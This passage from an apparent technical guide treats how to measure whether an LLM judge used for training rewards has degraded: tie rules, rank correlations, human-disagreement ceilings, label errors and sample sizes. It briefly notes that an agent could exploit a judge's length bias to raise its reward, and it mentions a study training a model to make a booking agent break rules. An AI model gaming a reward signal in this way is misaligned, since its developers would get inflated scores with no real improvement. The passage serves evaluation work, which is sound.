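### Pairs, ties and saturated scores

When people label which of two outputs is better, the natural metric is pairwise accuracy, the share of pairs in which the judge and the human prefer the same output. If the judge scores each output separately, it may give both the same score, so the metric needs a rule for ties.

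Ties become common when a judge's scores saturate (crowd together near the top of the scale). The judge's scores in *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* moved in this direction during training. A version update can also produce ties. Zhang and Yang found that 93% of research proposals shared one score after such an update, which means that at least 86% of all possible pairs were tied.

To see what the tie rule does, suppose a gold set contains 200 pairs. At the start, the judge ranks 150 correctly, reverses 40 and ties 10. Later, it gives almost every output a 9 or a 10, and it ranks 100 pairs correctly, reverses 20 and ties 80.

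| How the metric counts a tie | Start | Later |
|---|---|---|
| As wrong | 75% | 50% |
| As half right | 77.5% | 70% |
| Not at all (pair left out) | 79% | 83% |
| As right | 80% | 90% |

The same verdicts can look like a collapse, a moderate decline or an improvement, depending on how ties are counted. It is easy to count ties as correct by accident. This happens when the file lists the preferred output first and the script checks whether the first score is *at least* as high as the second. A judge that gave every output a 10 would then have an accuracy of 100%.

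Leaving out ties is also risky, because the metric then covers only the pairs that the judge can still separate, and these change at every iteration. Counting ties as wrong is easier to justify, because the judge missed a difference that people saw, but it penalises a tie as much as a reversal. In GRPO, the training algorithm from the shopping example, two attempts with equal rewards receive equal values of $A_i$, so the agent learns nothing from a tie about which attempt was better. A reversal is more harmful because it trains the agent towards the worse attempt.

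Half credit for ties is the best default. It gives the accuracy that the judge would reach on average if a coin toss settled its ties, so a judge that gives every output the same score gets 50%. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, also counts ties as half in the rank-based tests of the evalstats package. The developer should log the share of ties separately, because a rise from 5% to 40% would explain a drop in accuracy that the accuracy figure alone can't.

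People also sometimes find two outputs equally good. The human labels don't change, so the developer can safely remove these ties before training, and the same pairs will remain at every iteration.

### When all scores rise together

If people give numerical scores, the developer can compare the order in which people and the judge rank the items. Spearman's correlation ranks the $n$ items twice, once by human score and once by judge score. With $d_i$ as the difference between the two ranks of item $i$, and no ties,

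$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6 \sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

Tied items share their average rank, and the coefficient is then the ordinary correlation between the two lists of ranks. Kendall's tau instead counts pairs of items. If the judge orders $C$ pairs as people do and reverses $D$, the simplest version is

$$\tau_a = \frac{C - D}{n(n-1)/2}$$

If no human scores are tied, $\tau_a$ is pairwise accuracy on a different scale: accuracy with half credit for ties equals $(1+\tau_a)/2$.

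A common variant, $\tau_b$, divides by $\sqrt{U_H U_J}$, where $U_H$ is the number of pairs that people leave untied and $U_J$ is the number that the judge leaves untied. This hides part of the loss of agreement caused by saturation. With the counts from the 200 pairs above, $\tau_a$ falls from 0.55 to 0.40, but $\tau_b$ falls only from 0.56 to 0.52. Spearman's correlation has a similar problem because it divides by the spread of the judge's ranks, which ties reduce.

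Rank correlations also can't detect a uniform rise in scores. Suppose people score five runs 2, 4, 5, 7 and 8 out of 10, and the judge gives the same scores. Later the judge adds two points to each, giving 4, 6, 7, 9 and 10. The order hasn't changed, so both coefficients stay at 1. Quadratic-weighted kappa, which compares the scores themselves, falls from 1 to 0.70. The mean signed difference (the judge's score minus the human score, averaged over the items) rises from 0 to 2, and its positive sign shows that the judge now scores higher than people do.

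Such a rise is harmless if training uses only the order of the outputs or the differences between their scores. GRPO subtracts the average reward of the group, so adding two points to every attempt leaves $A_i$ unchanged. The rise matters when the pipeline compares the scores with something fixed. With a pass mark of 6, the judge in the example used to pass two runs and now passes four, including those that people scored 4 and 5. If badly formatted attempts receive a fixed penalty and only the other attempts gain two points, the gap between them grows by two points. The average reward also rises, even though the outputs have not improved.

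A uniform rise in scores may not stay uniform, because scales have a maximum. If each of the five scores rose by one more point, up to that maximum, they would become 5, 7, 8, 10 and 10, and the judge's scores would no longer distinguish the two best runs.

### High agreement and false findings

Developers often treat a high kappa or correlation as sufficient reason to trust comparisons based on the judge's scores, such as "iteration 10's outputs are better than iteration 5's". Arawjo tested this reasoning in simulations. A simulated judge with various biases scored groups of outputs that had the same true quality, and Arawjo used a standard statistical test to check for a difference between the groups. Arawjo calls a significant difference a false positive, meaning a spurious difference between groups rather than an output that the judge wrongly accepts. A sound procedure should produce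 false positives in about 5% of cases.

Arawjo plotted the rate of spurious findings against five agreement metrics. For pass–fail data, a higher Cohen's kappa meant fewer spurious findings, but the rate could still be about 37% at a kappa of 0.81. For grades from 1 to 5, Arawjo used three metrics, including quadratic-weighted kappa and ICC(2,1), an intraclass correlation that also accounts for differences in the raters' average scores. The rate was highest at values between 0.80 and 0.90, which researchers conventionally call "almost perfect", and returned to 5% only above 0.99. For continuous scores, the rate rose steadily as Pearson's correlation increased.

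A wider set of simulations covered up to eleven metrics. Percent agreement and AC1 were no safer, because the same value could occur when error was very unlikely or nearly certain.

The cause is bias that differs between the groups, since an equal shift in all groups cancels out in a comparison. The surprising peak at high agreement probably occurs because a judge with little random noise agrees closely with people, but its scores are also precise enough that even a small bias in favour of one group becomes statistically significant.

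Real essays gave the same result. Six language models graded 860 essays by English learners on four topics, and their average grades reached a quadratic-weighted kappa of 0.66 with trained human raters on a random sample. The models' grades differed significantly between topics ($p \approx 0.0002$), but the human grades for all the essays did not ($p = 0.47$). The models had graded one topic slightly too generously and another slightly too strictly.

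In training, the groups are the outputs of different iterations. Arawjo gives a simulated example of a judge that favours long answers. A new prompt improved the answers by 1.5 points out of 25 but also made them shorter, and the difference in the judge's scores was −0.08, even though its ICC(2,1) with the human labels was 0.83. If an agent learns to write longer answers, the same bias could raise its reward without any improvement in the answers. To prevent such errors, Arawjo recommends having people label a random sample from every group and using those labels to correct the comparison, however high the agreement is.

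The simulations don't show which metric reacts fastest when a judge changes, so we can't use them to choose which one to track on a gold set. But they give a reason to calculate error rates separately for outputs that differ in a way the agent could exploit, such as length.

### A recommendation for each type of label

The developer should choose one headline metric before training and log the errors in each direction beside it. Someone choosing among eight metrics afterwards can nearly always find one that hasn't fallen, such as AC1 in the 400-run example.

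| Human labels | Headline metric | Log beside it |
|---|---|---|
| Pass or fail | Percent agreement | False-positive and false-negative rates |
| Ordered grades | Quadratic-weighted kappa | Shares graded too high and too low |
| Preferred output in a pair | Pairwise accuracy, ties count half | Share of ties; error rates when people prefer the longer output and when they prefer the shorter |
| Numerical scores | Kendall's $\tau_a$ | Mean signed difference; false-positive and false-negative rates at a fixed pass mark |

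Percent agreement is a useful choice because it is easy to interpret and each changed verdict moves it by a known amount, which makes a drop simple to trace to individual items. It is insensitive to leniency and hardly moved in the example, but this does no harm as long as the false-positive rate has its own alarm. For unordered categories, such as different reasons for failure, Cohen's kappa is a reasonable headline metric, with a table showing which categories the judge confuses. If the reward depends on a pass mark, the false-positive and false-negative rates at that mark belong in the log for ordered grades too.

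The version records described in the previous section should also state the metric's weights, pass mark and tie rule, and name the software that computes it. Gwet (2019), in *Computing Chance-Corrected Agreement Coefficients (CAC)*, provides R functions for kappa, alpha and AC1 with several sets of weights, so nobody could reproduce the figure from a log entry that reads only "weighted kappa". The target value should be chosen as carefully as the formula, because people disagree among themselves and even a perfect judge would score below 100% on most of these metrics.

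## How human disagreement limits the agreement a judge can reach

When people disagree about an item, no verdict can match all of them. The maximum possible agreement on a human-labelled set with such items is therefore below 100%, and a developer who doesn't know that maximum can't tell whether a judge with 78% agreement is mediocre or nearly perfect. Human disagreement also makes a decline in the judge's quality look smaller than it is.

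### The best possible judge and a second person

Suppose 80% of the relevant people would pass a certain run of the shopping agent and 20% would fail it. If a share $p$ of people choose one of two verdicts, two people drawn at random agree with probability

$$p^2 + (1-p)^2$$

If a fraction $p$ of people prefer one of two verdicts, two people chosen at random agree with probability $p^2 + (1-p)^2$, which is 68% for $p = 0.8$. A judge that always gives the more popular verdict agrees with a random person with probability $\max(p, 1-p)$, or 80%. A second person does worse because they hold the minority view a fifth of the time. Agreement between two people is therefore a useful benchmark for a judge, but not an upper limit.

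The ceiling also depends on how many people label each item. If each person independently picks the popular verdict with probability $p = 0.8$, the majority of three votes matches that verdict with probability $p^3 + 3p^2(1-p) = 0.896$, so the best judge can agree with the majority label about 90% of the time. With five votes, the ceiling is 94%. A developer who replaces single labels with majority votes during a run will therefore see agreement rise even if the judge stays the same.

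For a whole gold set, the ceiling is the average over the items. Human–human agreement alone doesn't determine it. Imagine one set where people split 80 to 20 on every item, and another where they are unanimous on 36% of items and evenly split on the rest. Two random people agree 68% of the time in both sets. But the best judge reaches 80% in the first and only 68% in the second, because nobody can predict an even split. In general, if two random people agree on a share $h$ of the items, the ceiling $C$ against one random person lies in the range

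$$h \;\le\; C \;\le\; \frac{1+\sqrt{2h-1}}{2}$$

The ceiling is at the upper end of its range when people are split in the same proportion on every item, and at the lower end when they are either unanimous or evenly split on each item. In the web-agent collection of Lù and colleagues, two experts agreed about success 89.3% of the time, which puts the ceiling between 89.3% and 94.3%. A developer needs only two labels per item to calculate this range.

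How much people disagree depends on what they are comparing. *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) reports AC2 (a weighted version of AC1) between 0.37 and 0.55 for people comparing chat models' answers, with lower values when the models won about equally often. On a core set, the ceiling on judge–human agreement stays the same because the items and labels don't change. On fresh slices, the ceiling can fall if the agent's outputs become harder to tell apart, and judge–human agreement may then drop even though the judge is no worse.

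### Judges that agree with people more than people do

In *ReFigBench*, Fan, Wei and colleagues (2026) had coding agents rebuild 1,000 scientific figures as editable PowerPoint slides. A GPT-5.4 judge scored each slide out of 100, and people compared pairs of slides without knowing which system had made them. The judge gave the higher score to the slide the person preferred in 72.4% of the 2,990 comparisons where the person had a preference. Two people who compared the same pair agreed only 59.1% of the time.

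The formula above gives a ceiling of at most 71% for human agreement of 59.1%, slightly below the judge's 72.4%. The gap could be sampling error, because only 154 pairs had more than one annotator, which gives the 59.1% a standard error of about 4 points. Ties are a bigger problem. The judge's 72.4% excludes comparisons that people called ties, but Fan and colleagues don't state whether the 59.1% does too. When they count ties as a third possible answer, the judge agrees with people on only 51% to 53% of comparisons. It is therefore uncertain whether this judge agrees with people more often than they agree with each other.

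The results by score margin are more informative.

| Difference between the judge's two scores | Comparisons | Judge agrees with the person |
|---|---|---|
| Under 2 points | 306 | 46.7% |
| 2 to 5 points | 610 | 58.2% |
| 5 to 10 points | 816 | 70.2% |
| 10 points or more | 1,258 | 87.0% |

The judge agreed with people on 87% of the clearest pairs, which shows that an average ceiling on agreement doesn't apply to every part of a gold set. People probably agree more with each other on those pairs too. On the closest pairs, the judge does no better than chance. This is partly because its scores are noisy, typically varying by about 3 points between runs for the same slide, but people may also be split on those pairs. When Fan and colleagues averaged three runs, overall agreement rose to 75.1%.

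Reporting only the pairs with a wide margin would let each new version of the judge select different pairs, which is also the drawback of leaving out ties.

In *A Think Block Is Conditioning, Not a Plan*, Xu, Zeng and Zhao (2026) studied image generators that write a short text before drawing. A judge scored how well each image showed its subject, from 0 to 2, and four people independently scored 168 of the images. The average quadratic-weighted kappa between pairs of people was 0.53. The judge's kappa was 0.53 to 0.58 with each person and 0.73 with their majority verdict.

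The judge's kappa of 0.73 was measured against the majority opinion of four people, which is less noisy than one person's opinion. Xu and colleagues point out that 0.73 is higher than the kappa between any two people, but this comparison makes the judge look better than it is. The judge agreed with individuals about as well as another person would have. The researchers also chose equal numbers of images at each of the judge's scores, so these kappas don't describe agreement on ordinary output.

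They concluded that replacing the judge with a fifth person would not make the measurement more reliable. In a second experiment, they found a bias that the first had missed. Two people scored images for 40 new prompts, and the researchers compared images drawn from a short reference description with images drawn from the generator's own text. The judge scored the first group 0.38 points higher, while the people's scores for the two groups differed by only 0.03, with a standard error of 0.11. As in Arawjo's simulations, good agreement with people did not rule out a bias towards one type of output.

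### Why a few raters make the ceiling look too high

The developer has to estimate $p$ for each item from a handful of labels. The obvious estimate, the share of raters who voted with the majority, is too high on average because each rater's vote helps decide the majority. With one rater per item, the share is always 100%.

Five people who toss coins split 3–2 in 62.5% of cases, 4–1 in 31.25% and 5–0 in 6.25%. The average majority share is

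$$0.625 \times 0.6 + 0.3125 \times 0.8 + 0.0625 \times 1 = 0.6875$$

This suggests a ceiling of 69%, although no judge can be expected to match a given labeller more than half the time on items where labellers split evenly between two labels. The table shows that the error is largest on contested items.

| Raters per item | Apparent ceiling if people split evenly | Apparent ceiling if they split 80 to 20 |
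|---|---|---|
| 3 | 75% | 84% |
| 5 | 69% | 81% |
| 10 | 62% | 80% |
| True ceiling | 50% | 80% |

Zhu, Hirsch and colleagues (2026), in *TASTE*, had five professional designers compare each pair of AI-generated graphic designs. They report a "single-rater ceiling" of 74.1%, which they describe as the accuracy of one designer against the majority of the other four. However, their formula divides the larger number of votes by five, so it includes the designer's own vote. The designers split 5–0 on 17.3% of pairs, 4–1 on 36.1% and 3–2 on 46.6%, which gives an average majority share of 74.1%. Five random votes per pair would give about 69% by the same formula, only about five points lower.

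The same splits show how often a designer really matches the other four. On a 5–0 pair, all five designers do. On a 4–1 pair, four of the five do. On a 3–2 pair, each of the three designers in the majority faces a 2–2 tie among the others, which counts as half a match, and the remaining two face a majority against them. The result is

$$0.173 \times 1 + 0.361 \times 0.8 + 0.466 \times 0.3 = 0.602$$

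Zhu and colleagues also trained a small model on their data, and it reached 61.1%, which they describe as approaching the ceiling of 74.1%. The model may already be about as accurate as a single designer, though the comparison is inexact because it had to predict the majority choice of all five designers.

A judge could also be more accurate than a single designer. Any two designers agreed on about 57.6% of pairs, so the highest agreement a judge could reach with one designer is between 57.6% and 69.5%. A model that always chose the more popular design could agree with the majority of five designers on as much as 83% of pairs. Zhu and colleagues consider any accuracy above 78% suspect, probably the result of leaked test data or faulty labels, but a very good model might exceed 78% legitimately.

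Inoshita (2026), in *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation*, tries to correct the bias. The paper's starting point is the lowest error any model can have against a random annotator. For item $i$, this is

$$e_i^* = 1 - \max_y p_i(y)$$

where $p_i(y)$ is the share of people who would give label $y$. Texts in the main dataset have only 3.4 annotators on average, so the observed shares are unreliable. Inoshita first estimates from the whole dataset how common unanimous and divided items are, and then combines this distribution with the few votes on each item.

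Suppose, for example, that items are marked pass or fail, and that the true share of people who would pass an item is spread evenly between 0% and 100% across items. The true ceiling is then 75%, but averaging the majority shares from three raters per item gives 83%. An item with three identical votes has an expected ceiling of 81%, not 100%, and an item with a 2–1 vote has one of 69%. Both kinds of item are equally common, so the average is the correct 75%. With real data the spread is unknown, so the estimated ceiling depends on how the developer estimates the spread.

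The estimated limit can depend heavily on the method. For seven classes of emotion, Inoshita estimates the lowest possible error at 25.8% without a correction and 39.1% with the strongest one. A public classifier had an error of 38.8%, so it had either a lot of room to improve or none, depending on the method. Some of the disagreement comes from careless annotation, which Inoshita estimates and removes to get a more cautious figure. The only claim that held across all the methods was that human disagreement accounts for at least about a third of the classifier's error.

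Inoshita estimates the ceiling from half of each item's annotators and scores the classifier against the other half, so that accidental features of the labels don't bias both figures. Developers with only two or three labels per item can use pairwise agreement and the range given earlier, since pairwise agreement avoids this bias by never comparing a vote with itself.

### The ceiling for graded scores

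If people give numerical scores, the gold label is usually their average. This average contains some noise, because a different group of people would have produced a slightly different one. Its reliability is the share of its variance that reflects real differences between the items. If the judge's scores have a correlation of $r_{\text{true}}$ with the averages that the whole population would give, the correlation with the gold labels is

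$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}} \sqrt{\text{reliability}}$$

A perfect judge has $r_{\text{true}} = 1$, so its ceiling is the square root of the reliability.

Parkinson, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Caption-Mediated Perceived-Safety Estimation for Pedestrian Routing*, calculated this for a classifier that rates how safe streets look. They collected 3,669 ratings of 494 street images on a scale from 1 to 5. To measure reliability, they repeatedly divided each image's raters into two random halves and correlated the halves' averages. The correlation was 0.356. Each half contains only half the ratings, so they applied the Spearman–Brown formula, which gives the reliability of the full set:

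$$\frac{2 \times 0.356}{1 + 0.356} = 0.525$$

The square root of 0.525 is 0.72, slightly less than the paper's 0.737. More ratings per image would raise the ceiling, which Parkinson and colleagues estimate at 0.37 with one rating, 0.78 with ten and 0.87 with twenty.

The noise also makes any decline look smaller. If a judge's true correlation with people fell from 0.60 to 0.50, the observed correlation on these images would fall from 0.43 to 0.36. The formula applies to Pearson's correlation. Kendall's $\tau_a$ has no equally simple formula, but the developer can calculate $\tau_a$ between two groups of raters as a benchmark.

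### How label errors hide a drop

The label error rate $e$ is the share of gold labels that differ from what most of the relevant people would say. Let $a$ be the share of items on which the judge agrees with most people. With two possible verdicts, judge and label coincide when both are right or both are wrong. If their errors are independent, the observed agreement is

$$A = a(1-e) + (1-a)e = e + (1-2e)\,a$$

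When $a$ falls, $A$ falls by only $1-2e$ times as much. Suppose the shopping agent's gold set has 400 single labels and a label error rate of 20%. An update to the judge makes 20 correct verdicts wrong, a true drop of 5 points. About 16 of those items have correct labels, so the judge loses 16 matches. The other four have wrong labels, which the judge now matches. Logged agreement therefore falls by 12 matches, or 3 points.

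If people split 80 to 20 on every item, extra labels reduce this problem as follows.

| Labels per item | Label error rate | Agreement ceiling | A true 5-point drop appears as |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 80% | 3.0 points |
| 3 (majority) | 10.4% | 89.6% | 4.0 points |
| 5 (majority) | 5.8% | 94.2% | 4.4 points |

Detecting a smaller visible drop takes more items, so the developer must choose between spending the budget on more items and spending it on more labels per item. The developer can also use the formula to work back from the observed agreement. With $e = 0.2$, an observed agreement of 74% means the judge agrees with most people on $(0.74 - 0.2)/0.6 = 90\%$ of the items.

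Real gold sets mix clear and contested items, and a judge may get worse on one kind more than the other. If it starts making mistakes on items where people are unanimous, the full drop shows in the agreement rate. On items where people are evenly split, a changed verdict is as likely to raise agreement as to lower it.

Label errors distort the false-positive rate even more when people reject few runs. Suppose most people would pass 320 of 400 runs and reject the other 80. If 5% of the labels in each group are wrong, the gold set contains 92 rejected runs, 16 of which are good. A perfect judge would pass those 16 and appear to have a false-positive rate of 17%. Having a second person check every item labelled as rejected is therefore worthwhile, and here it means checking 92 items instead of 400.

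### When the judge and the labellers make the same mistakes

The factor $1-2e$ assumes that the judge's errors are independent of the labellers'. If a share $s$ of the judge's newly wrong verdicts falls on items whose labels are also wrong, the factor becomes $1-2s$. With independent errors, $s$ equals $e$. If $s$ is one half, agreement stays the same as the judge gets worse, and if $s$ is higher, agreement rises. Suppose 12 of the 20 newly wrong verdicts in the earlier example fall on items with wrong labels. The judge then loses 8 matches and gains 12, so agreement rises by 1 point.

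Two causes mentioned earlier are that labellers may see the same incomplete set of screenshots as the judge, and that they may adopt a model's suggestions. A judge trained on one person's labels can also learn that person's habits, including those most people don't share.

In the last case, the judge can even exceed the ceiling, because the ceiling applies to predicting a random person's label, not a particular person's. Agreement above the estimated ceiling is therefore a reason to investigate. Inoshita treats a classifier's error as an alarm if it is below the estimated minimum by more than the margin of uncertainty. The estimated ceiling may be too low, test labels may have leaked, or the ceiling may have been calculated for a different kind of label than the one used for scoring.

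More labels from the same group don't help if everyone in it misses the same things. For the screenshots, a better check is to give a few labellers the complete records of a random subset of runs and see how many labels change.

### Telling human disagreement from a bad judge

Low agreement between a judge and human labellers should be compared with the agreement among the humans on the same items. In *Beyond Social Pressure*, described earlier, two people agreed with each other no more than the judge agreed with them, so human disagreement is enough to explain the judge's low score.

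By contrast, the street-safety classifier of Parkinson and colleagues had a correlation of 0.26 with people's ratings, far below the ceiling of 0.72. A second system, which had scored 44% higher on their development benchmark, reached only 0.25. Noise in the ratings can't explain either result. Parkinson and colleagues suspect the training data, which consisted of 49 images from elsewhere.

Some questions about agents leave people little room to disagree. Mishra, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *PROBE*, trained a language model to pose as a customer and get a flight-booking agent to break as many of its 20 rules as possible. Programs checked 16 of the rules. For the other four, the researchers used a language-model judge as part of the check, for example to decide whether the customer had explicitly confirmed a booking. After a study with human labels, they also re-scored every method with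 deterministic checks. The share of rules that the trained testers got the agent to break fell from 60% under the original checks to 55% under the deterministic ones.

Most people who read a transcript should agree on whether the customer confirmed the booking. Suppose two people agreed on 97% of such cases, while the judge matched them on 60%. The ceiling on the judge's agreement would be at least 97%, so nearly all of the gap would come from the judge's errors. More labels wouldn't help, and the developer should correct the judge's prompt or use a program instead, as Mishra and colleagues did in their re-scoring. If the two people had agreed on only 60%, the developer should first check whether the labelling instructions were clear.

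### Acceptance rules based on human agreement

Some researchers decide whether a judge is good enough by comparing judge–human agreement with human–human agreement. *A Framework for Evaluation and Use of Automated Scoring* (Williamson, Xi and Breyer, 2012) proposed such a rule for programs that grade essays. The quadratic-weighted kappa between the program and a human grader should be at least 0.70 and no more than 0.10 below the kappa between two human graders.

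The judge that Xu and colleagues tested shows why both conditions matter. Its kappa with individuals was 0.53 to 0.58, and pairs of people reached 0.53, so it easily meets the second condition, which required only 0.43. It fails the first condition when compared with individuals but passes when compared with the majority vote, where its kappa was 0.73. Anyone who uses a fixed threshold therefore has to state how many people's votes make up the reference.

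Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025) developed a statistical version in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*. It needs at least three annotators and works as follows:

1. Leave out one annotator, and for each item compare how well the judge and that annotator match the remaining ones.
2. Calculate the share of items on which the judge does at least as well as the annotator, and the share on which the annotator does at least as well as the judge.
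3. Test whether the judge's share is higher than the annotator's share minus an allowance $\varepsilon$, which reflects how much cheaper the judge is than a person.
4. Repeat this for every annotator. The judge passes if it succeeds against at least half of them.

This is a sensible way to decide whether a model can replace an annotator, but it can be too lenient for a judge that provides rewards. Take three annotators and pass–fail items on which people always split 80 to 20. If the judge agrees with most people on a share $a$ of the items and its errors are independent of theirs, the expected difference between the two shares is

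$$0.6\,(a - 0.8)$$

With enough items, the judge passes at $\varepsilon = 0.1$ if $a$ is above 63%. At $\varepsilon = 0.2$, the threshold is 47%, so a judge that labels by coin toss would pass. More annotators make the test stricter, because the remaining group represents the majority view more reliably. With a very large group, the thresholds would rise to 70% and 60%.

Such rules are also a poor way to detect a judge getting worse during training. On the same items, a judge that always gives the popular verdict starts at 80% agreement with single labels. Its agreement can drop 12 points before it reaches the 68% expected of a second person, and by then the judge contradicts the majority on one item in five. An acceptance rule can help a developer decide whether to start training with a judge, but once training has begun, the developer should compare each new agreement figure with the judge's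 starting value.

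## How many labels are needed to detect a given drop

The number of gold labels needed to detect a drop in agreement depends on the size of the drop, the accuracy of the labels and the number of verdicts that changed between the two versions of the judge. A developer should estimate all three before paying for labels. If the set is too small, comparisons will usually show no significant change even when the judge has become worse.

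### Significance level and power

A comparison of two judge versions can raise a false alarm or miss a real fall in the judge's agreement with people. True agreement is agreement on the whole population of runs from which the developer drew the gold set. The significance level $\alpha$ is the probability of an alarm when true agreement has not changed. Power is the probability of an alarm when true agreement has fallen by a given amount $d$.

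Researchers usually choose a significance level of 5% and a power of 80%, so they accept missing one in five drops of the size they planned for. The calculations below use these values and a one-sided test, in which only a drop can trigger an alarm. They apply to a single comparison, and a developer who tests at every iteration needs a stricter significance level.

### Comparing verdicts item by item

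When the judge in the first section fell from 320 matches to 308, both versions had scored the same 400 items, so the strength of the evidence depended on how many verdicts changed in each direction. To measure it, let $b$ be the number of items on which the old version matched the label and the new one doesn't, and $g$ the number on which the reverse happened. Agreement has fallen by $(b-g)/n$. On all other items the two versions did equally well, so these items say nothing about which version is better. If true agreement hasn't changed, each changed verdict is as likely to count towards $b$ as towards $g$. McNemar's test, which the psychologist Quinn McNemar published in 1947, uses this fact:

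$$z = \frac{b-g}{\sqrt{b+g}}$$

At the one-sided 5% level, the test flags a drop when $z$ exceeds 1.645. If twelve verdicts became wrong and none became right, $z$ is 3.46, which is very strong evidence of a decline. If forty became wrong and twenty-eight became right, the net loss is still twelve, but $z$ is only 1.46. Chance alone would produce a fall at least that large about 7% of the time.

When few verdicts have changed, the developer should calculate the probability from the binomial distribution, as for coin tosses, instead of using $z$. For paired pass–fail data with 15 to 100 items, Arawjo recommends the "mid-p" version, which counts only half the probability of the exact result observed. For the size of the drop, Arawjo recommends the Bonett–Price interval, which adds one to both $b$ and $g$ and two to $n$ before applying the usual formula. This interval runs from 1.2 to 4.8 points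 when the counts are twelve and none, and from −1.1 to 7.1 points when they are forty and twenty-eight. In Arawjo's simulations with paired pass–fail data, bootstrap intervals, which come from repeatedly resampling the items, were too narrow even with 100 items.

### The number of items

To plan a gold set, let each item count as +1 if the new version loses a match, −1 if it gains one and 0 otherwise. The average of these values is the drop $d$. If a share $c$ of the verdicts changed, the average of their squares is $c$, so their variance is $c - d^2$. With no drop, the variance is $c$. The alarm therefore needs a total of at least $z_\alpha\sqrt{nc}$, and the expected total $nd$ has to exceed this by $z_\beta\sqrt{n(c-d^2)}$ to reach the desired power. Solving for $n$ gives

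$$n = \frac{\left(z_\alpha\sqrt{c} + z_\beta\sqrt{c-d^2}\right)^2}{d^2}$$

with $z_\alpha = 1.645$ for a one-sided 5% level and $z_\beta = 0.842$ for 80% power. The last column of the table shows what the developer would need if each version scored its own separate set of items and agreement started at 80%.

| True drop | 5% of verdicts changed | 10% changed | 20% changed | Two separate sets, items in each |
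|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points | impossible | 60 | 122 | 231 |
| 5 points | 122 | 245 | 493 | 861 |
| 3 points | 341 | 685 | 1,372 | 2,318 |
| 2 points | 771 | 1,544 | 3,089 | 5,127 |
| 1 point | 3,089 | 6,180 | 12,363 | 20,151 |

Detecting a drop half as large takes about four times as many items, while halving the share of changed verdicts halves the number of items needed. The figures for a 5-point drop with 5% of verdicts changed and a 10-point drop with 10% changed are rough, because only about six verdicts would change in each case. Higher power or a stricter significance level also requires more items. For a 5-point drop with 10% changed, 90% power takes 339 items, and a 1% significance level with 80% power takes 399.

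A gold set of 400 items can detect a drop of 2.8 points if 5% of verdicts change, 3.9 points if 10% change and 5.5 points if 20% change. If the shopping agent's judge really got 3 points worse and 10% of its verdicts changed, the developer would have a 60% chance of detecting it.

Before training, $c$ is a guess. *Continuous Integration of Machine Learning Models with ease.ml/ci* (Renggli, Karlaš and colleagues, 2019), which describes a system that automatically tests each new version of a classifier, gives some evidence on its size. In the paper's demonstration, successive versions of an emotion classifier differed on no more than 10% of predictions. Five well-known image classifiers from several years of research differed by up to 25% in which images they got right. A developer can get a better estimate by updating the judge once in a pilot run and counting the changed verdicts.

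The judge's sampling noise also raises $c$ but not $d$. If 8% of verdicts differ between two passes of an unchanged judge and an update changes another 5%, $c$ is roughly 13%. Detecting a 3-point drop then takes about 890 items instead of 341. Taking the majority verdict of several passes reduces this noise, and the extra judge calls cost much less than 550 more labels.

### An upper limit that needs no labels

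With pass–fail verdicts, agreement can't fall by more than the share of verdicts that changed. If two versions of the shopping judge differ on 4 of 400 gold items, their agreement with the human labels differs by at most one percentage point. This limit holds whatever the labels are, so the developer can also compare the two versions on thousands of unlabelled runs. If very few verdicts changed there, the judge can't have become much worse on that kind of run.

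Renggli and colleagues let users set such a limit as a test condition, for example that a new model may change at most 10% of the old model's predictions. For a judge in training, counting changed verdicts is a good first check after each update. A high count shows the developer where labels would be useful, but it doesn't mean the judge is worse, since all the changes could be corrections.

The limit is looser for the false-positive rate because its denominator is smaller. If people rejected 80 of the 400 runs and all four changes are new wrong passes, the false-positive rate rises by 5 percentage points.

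The limit also doesn't hold for metrics that use more than the verdict. Kuboyama (2026), in *How Many Labels Does Model Choice Need?*, studied classifiers that can decline to answer when their confidence is low. Two such classifiers can make identical predictions and still differ in quality, because one is more confident about its correct answers than the other. In ten comparisons of image classifiers, finding the better one with certainty took 68% to 91% of 10,000 labels. Similarly, two judge versions can pass the same runs but rank them differently. If the agent's reward depends on the scores, the developer has to count changed scores or changed rankings of pairs.

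### Labelling only the verdicts that changed

Runs that get the same verdict from both judge versions don't affect the difference between the versions, so people need to label only the runs where the verdicts differ. Both versions first score a large unlabelled pool of $n$ runs. If a fraction $c$ of the verdicts change, people label about $n \times c$ runs. For a 2-point drop with 10% of verdicts changed, the pool needs 1,544 runs, but people label only about 154 of them. At 20 minutes per run, this saves more than 460 hours. The 3,088 judge calls would cost about 39 dollars at the price Yang and colleagues paid for their web agent's judge.

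Renggli and colleagues use this method under much stricter requirements, estimating the difference in accuracy to within one percentage point with a failure probability of one in 10,000. If 10% of predictions changed, this takes 2,188 labels from a pool of about 21,900 items. Estimating a single model's accuracy with the same precision from a standard worst-case bound would take more than 46,000 labels. At their assumed five seconds per label, 2,188 labels take about three hours. The same number of 20-minute agent runs would take more than 700 hours, so developers who train agents will usually have to accept less certainty.

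The method assumes the pool still represents the runs of interest. Renggli and colleagues suggest collecting the whole pool at the start and labelling items from it as needed. This keeps comparisons between judge versions fair, but the pool gradually stops resembling what the agent produces.

Labelling only the changed verdicts shows how many wrong passes an update added or removed, but not how high agreement is. It also doesn't give the false-positive rate, because nobody knows how many runs in the pool people would reject. The developer can't add these labels to the gold set as if they were a random sample, because they come from runs on which two versions of the judge disagreed. The next update will change other verdicts, which will need their own labels. A fully labelled gold set is therefore still better for routine checks, and the pool is most useful when the gold set suggests a drop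 that is too small for it to confirm.

Hiding the verdicts from labellers matters even more here. When the two versions disagree and only two verdicts are possible, exactly one version matches each label, so a labeller who knew which was the new judge could easily favour or penalise it. If there are three or more categories, both versions can be wrong, so a changed verdict may not affect agreement.

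### More items or more labellers

Label errors don't affect the share of changed verdicts, but they shrink the measured drop from $d$ to $(1-2e)\,d$, where $e$ is the label error rate. The number of items needed grows with the inverse square of the measured drop, so a 20% error rate multiplies it by about $1/0.6^2 = 2.8$. With 10% of verdicts changed, detecting a true 5-point drop then takes 685 items instead of 245.

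Majority votes make more of the drop visible, but each item then costs three or five labels. The table continues the example.

| Labels per item | Visible drop | Items needed | Labels needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0 points | 685 | 685 |
| 3 (majority) | 3.96 points | 392 | 1,176 |
| 5 (majority) | 4.4 points | 314 | 1,570 |

Single labels win at every error rate below 50%. Going from one label to three multiplies the visible drop by

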